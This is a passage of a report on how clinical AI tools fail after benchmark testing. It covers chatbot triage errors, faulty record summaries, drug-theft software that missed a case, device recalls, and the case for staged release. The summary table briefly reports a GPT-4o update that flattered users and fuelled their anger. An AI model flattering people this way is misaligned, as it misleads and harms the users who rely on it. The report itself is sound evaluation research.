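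The transcripts show where the conversations failed. When talking with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of cases, so in nearly a third of them the user had no correct suggestion to choose. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models made 2.2 suggestions per conversation on average, of which only about a third were correct, and users chose among them little better than chance. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

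Bean and colleagues also tried to predict the result with fixed tests, using 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient, as some developers do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios.

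Nobody in the experiment was ill, and a frightened person may describe symptoms differently. The models date from 2024, and the much stronger ones now available may ask better questions and make fewer bad suggestions, though the researchers doubt that higher benchmark scores alone will lead to better results with real users. The experiment also found something closer to a missing benefit than to an injury, since people with chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as people without them. But the test was cheap, at about £2,900 for 1,298 participants paid £2.25 each. A developer could run such a test after the benchmark and before the silent trial.

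### Summaries of the medical record

Something similar happens when doctors edit AI drafts. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested a tool that drafts the summary of a patient's hospital stay. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes the pilot, which covered 100 admissions. Junior doctors changed less of the AI's drafts than of summaries that doctors had written, but senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more errors in those that began as AI drafts. Less editing was a misleading sign of quality here, probably because polished text makes people less careful. The amount of editing is a tempting measure because a computer can count it automatically.

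A Stanford pilot of software that wrote drafts overnight revealed a timing problem. The most common fault was missing information (25%), ahead of factual mistakes (20%), while invented content was rare (2%), according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the software had written the draft. A benchmark made from completed records would not contain this fault, because no new events occur after the draft is written.

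*Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports the results of an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. The preprint examined Epic IP Insights, a tool already in use that summarises records in a system of seven hospitals. On average, the tool drew on 5.8% of a patient's available notes. The researchers built a program that splits each summary into single facts and checks them against the record. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, about seven per summary. When staff regenerated a summary, the new one meant the same as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

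Yesil Science treats the flagged facts as fabricated, but the method does not establish that. The researchers validated their program against doctors on only five summaries. It agreed with them on 96.95% of the 295 facts, and if every disagreement was a false alarm, the true error rate would be nearer 9% than 12%. It is not always a fault that the tool reads few notes, since hospital notes repeat each other. The study counted errors in text and did not measure whether they harmed patients. Only 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed were comfortable relying on the tool with little checking, so clinicians probably catch many errors before acting on them. A hospital could have found most of these faults before release by running the tool on stored records and checking the facts.

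### Two faults that surfaced by chance

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in 2025 the NHS in London sent a healthy man in his mid-twenties a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, although he did not have diabetes. The next day, at a routine blood test he already had booked, the nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked through his record. An AI tool called Annie, made by Anima Health, had written a summary at around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, listed medicines with doses, and gave the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

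The safeguard was a staff member who reviews every summary. According to an NHS representative, the reviewer noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. The representative called it a one-off human error. That claim is hard to verify, because a similar mistake in the record of an older patient with several illnesses might look plausible. A silent trial would have shown how often the tool invents diagnoses. Measuring how often reviewers let them through requires limited live use, in which a second person compares a sample of saved summaries with the original letters.

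Patients are often the ones who notice such errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, about tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. One tool replaced a drug with another with a similar name. England's health service uses 27 different tools of this kind.

The other chance discovery concerns software that looks for hospital staff who steal drugs. At the Erlanger hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, a nurse anaesthetist took fentanyl left over from operations between March and June 2025, eventually almost daily. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* found the case in the state nursing board's order against him. The hospital used Sentri7, which compares the drugs taken from the cabinets with patients' records, but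 the software raised no alarm. Colleagues noticed him slurring his words and falling asleep on his feet, and a later audit found about five occasions when the software had failed to flag missing drugs.

Researchers had tested Sentri7 in a 2022 study, using two years of data from ten hospitals. It found all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs, sometimes more than a year before people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. With only 22 cases, a perfect result is still compatible with missing about one thief in eight. The bigger weakness is that the test could include only thieves who had been caught, and those who escape notice may steal in ways the software also misses.

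The cause at Erlanger is still in dispute. The nursing board wrote that the software was in an "initial learning phase", while a company executive said it has no such phase. A pharmacist at Johns Hopkins told CBS News that such programs work less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. If he is right, a fixed test with operating-room cases might have revealed the weakness. A hospital could also run a drill like the one for sepsis alerts, entering invented records of missing fentanyl to see how many the software flags.

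### How much goes unnoticed

People discovered both cases by chance, so there are probably others that nobody has noticed. American hospitals don't have to report when drug-monitoring software fails. According to the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026), no central body in American health care counts how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed to be wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. For 9%, about 11 people, an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures don't measure how often AI is wrong, because respondents may work with anywhere from one tool to 50, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer. The 35% who were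 unsure are the most telling result, because most of the respondents are responsible for knowing about errors. In August 2026 ECRI extended its confidential reporting service for faulty medical devices to AI errors and near misses, which should help, although it depends on someone recognising the error.

### Recalls

Recalls let us compare AI devices with and without clinical evidence across the whole American market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked up 950 devices in FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that FDA clears by the same route. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation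 had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

This supports testing before release, but it is weaker evidence on whether live testing is better than a benchmark, because the researchers counted a run on old data as validation. Devices tested on old data averaged 1.9 recalls each and devices with a prospective trial averaged 2.0, compared with 3.4 for devices with neither. On these figures, testing on live patients had no visible advantage over testing on old data.

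A later study suggests that the link between missing clinical studies and recalls is weaker. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. After they adjusted for other features, the estimated chance that a typical device would be recalled within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. One reason may be that makers recalled 12% of products that combine software with equipment but only 2% of software-only products.

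Ren and colleagues also sorted the problems reported for recalled devices. Problems with how people used the device were the most common (12 devices), followed by faults in running the software (11) and wrong outputs (10). Benchmarks are least able to reveal the first kind.

Recalls are still a poor measure of harm, because a maker that never checks its device will rarely find a reason to recall it. Public companies made 53% of the devices in the earlier study but accounted for 92% of the recalls, perhaps because more hospitals use their products and more people complain.

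### The cases side by side

The table adds the cases from earlier sections. Its last column depends on judgement, and in several rows on hindsight.

| System | Earlier test | How the fault came to light | Harm or fault | Could a better fixed test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids kidney model | AUROC 0.90 | Silent trial | Flagged every kidney as obstructed | Yes, with images in the new file format |
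| Epic sepsis model | AUROC 0.76 to 0.83 | One hospital's study, after wide adoption | Missed 67% of sepsis cases | Yes, with a clinical definition of sepsis |
| The same model during Covid | As above | Nurses' complaints | 43% more alerts | No |
| Chatbots in the Oxford experiment | Relevant condition named in 94.9% of cases | Test with volunteers | Users named one in under 34.5% | Two kinds of fixed test did not |
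| Penda's AI Consult | No unsafe advice in 99 audited cases | Limited live use | Clinicians left red alerts unresolved | No |
| qXR alerts in England | Accurate in earlier tests | Randomised trial | No faster diagnosis | No |
| NYU Langone summaries | Needed less editing | Pilot | More errors in the finished notes | No, the fault lay in the editing |
| Epic IP Insights | Not stated | Audit during general use | Program flagged 11.8% of facts | Yes, on stored records |
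| Annie | Not stated | Chance | False diagnoses in a patient's record | In part |
| Sentri7 | Found all 22 known thieves | Chance | Missed months of fentanyl theft | Perhaps, with operating-room cases |
| GPT-4o update | Tests "generally looked good" | General use | Flattered users and fuelled their anger | Yes, with a test for sycophancy |
| Waymo and school buses | Testing before release showed no fault | Monitoring on the road | Cars passed stopped buses | Yes, with the right scenario |

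In the five rows where a better fixed test would not have helped, the main problem was that people used the output badly or ignored it, a hospital had no capacity to act on it sooner, or the patients changed. The case for staged release is strongest for these harms.

In five other rows, a better test would have caught the problem, but in most of them somebody would have had to think of the right case first, as with the file format at SickKids. Live stages help because they present cases that nobody thought of, which developers can then add to the fixed test. The sepsis model is an exception, because researchers who knew when doctors order antibiotics could have predicted the flaw and asked for the right test in advance.

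Faults in the kidney model, the Oxford chatbots, Penda's tool and the NYU Langone summaries emerged while few or no patients were at risk, whereas those in Epic's sepsis model, Annie, Sentri7 and the GPT-4o update emerged in ordinary use.

### What is missing from the evidence

The table can't show how often staged release finds a harm, because it includes only cases where something went wrong and somebody wrote about it. Silent trials that confirmed the benchmark make less interesting reports, and some failures probably go unpublished. EAGLE, the lung-cancer model in New York, broadly met expectations in its silent trial, and so did the new version of the sepsis model when it went live. Nobody knows what share of silent trials broadly meet expectations. If it is nine in ten, hospitals may reasonably choose shorter trials for low-risk tools.

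Harm also means different things in different rows of the table, such as a wrong diagnosis in a record, extra alerts for nurses, or an expected benefit that did not occur. Even the number of recalled devices differed, with 60 in one study and 43 in the other, although both started from nearly the same FDA list.

Research on the later stages is especially thin. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after its development. Of the 628 records left after removing duplicates, only 18 met their criteria. Most came from rich countries, and many concerned radiology. They found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. Trials that test monitoring systems or response plans, rather than the AI tools themselves, remain "largely absent". One of the 18 studies describes a model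 that kept its accuracy while the clinical setting changed around it, so drift does not always do damage. The review left out regulators' files and hospitals' internal reports, so actual practice may be better or worse than the literature suggests.

The most direct evidence would come from randomly assigning hospitals to introduce a tool either in stages or all at once. Even trials of the tools themselves are rare. A recent paper is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A comparison of release methods would also have to be large. If one rollout in ten went seriously wrong without stages and one in 20 with them, researchers would need about 430 rollouts in each group to detect the difference, by the formula used for Penda's trial.

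A smaller trial could measure a more common outcome, such as the number of wrong outputs that reach clinicians in the first six months after hospitals buy the same product. Only half of the hospitals would begin with a silent trial. Health systems can randomise a release. One randomly assigned 284 doctors to a record-summary tool or usual care for 90 days before giving the tool to everyone, according to the trial entry on Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations. That trial tests whether the tool helps, so it can't show whether the order of release matters. Finding hospitals for the unstaged group should not be difficult, since Wong, Currey and colleagues report that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients.
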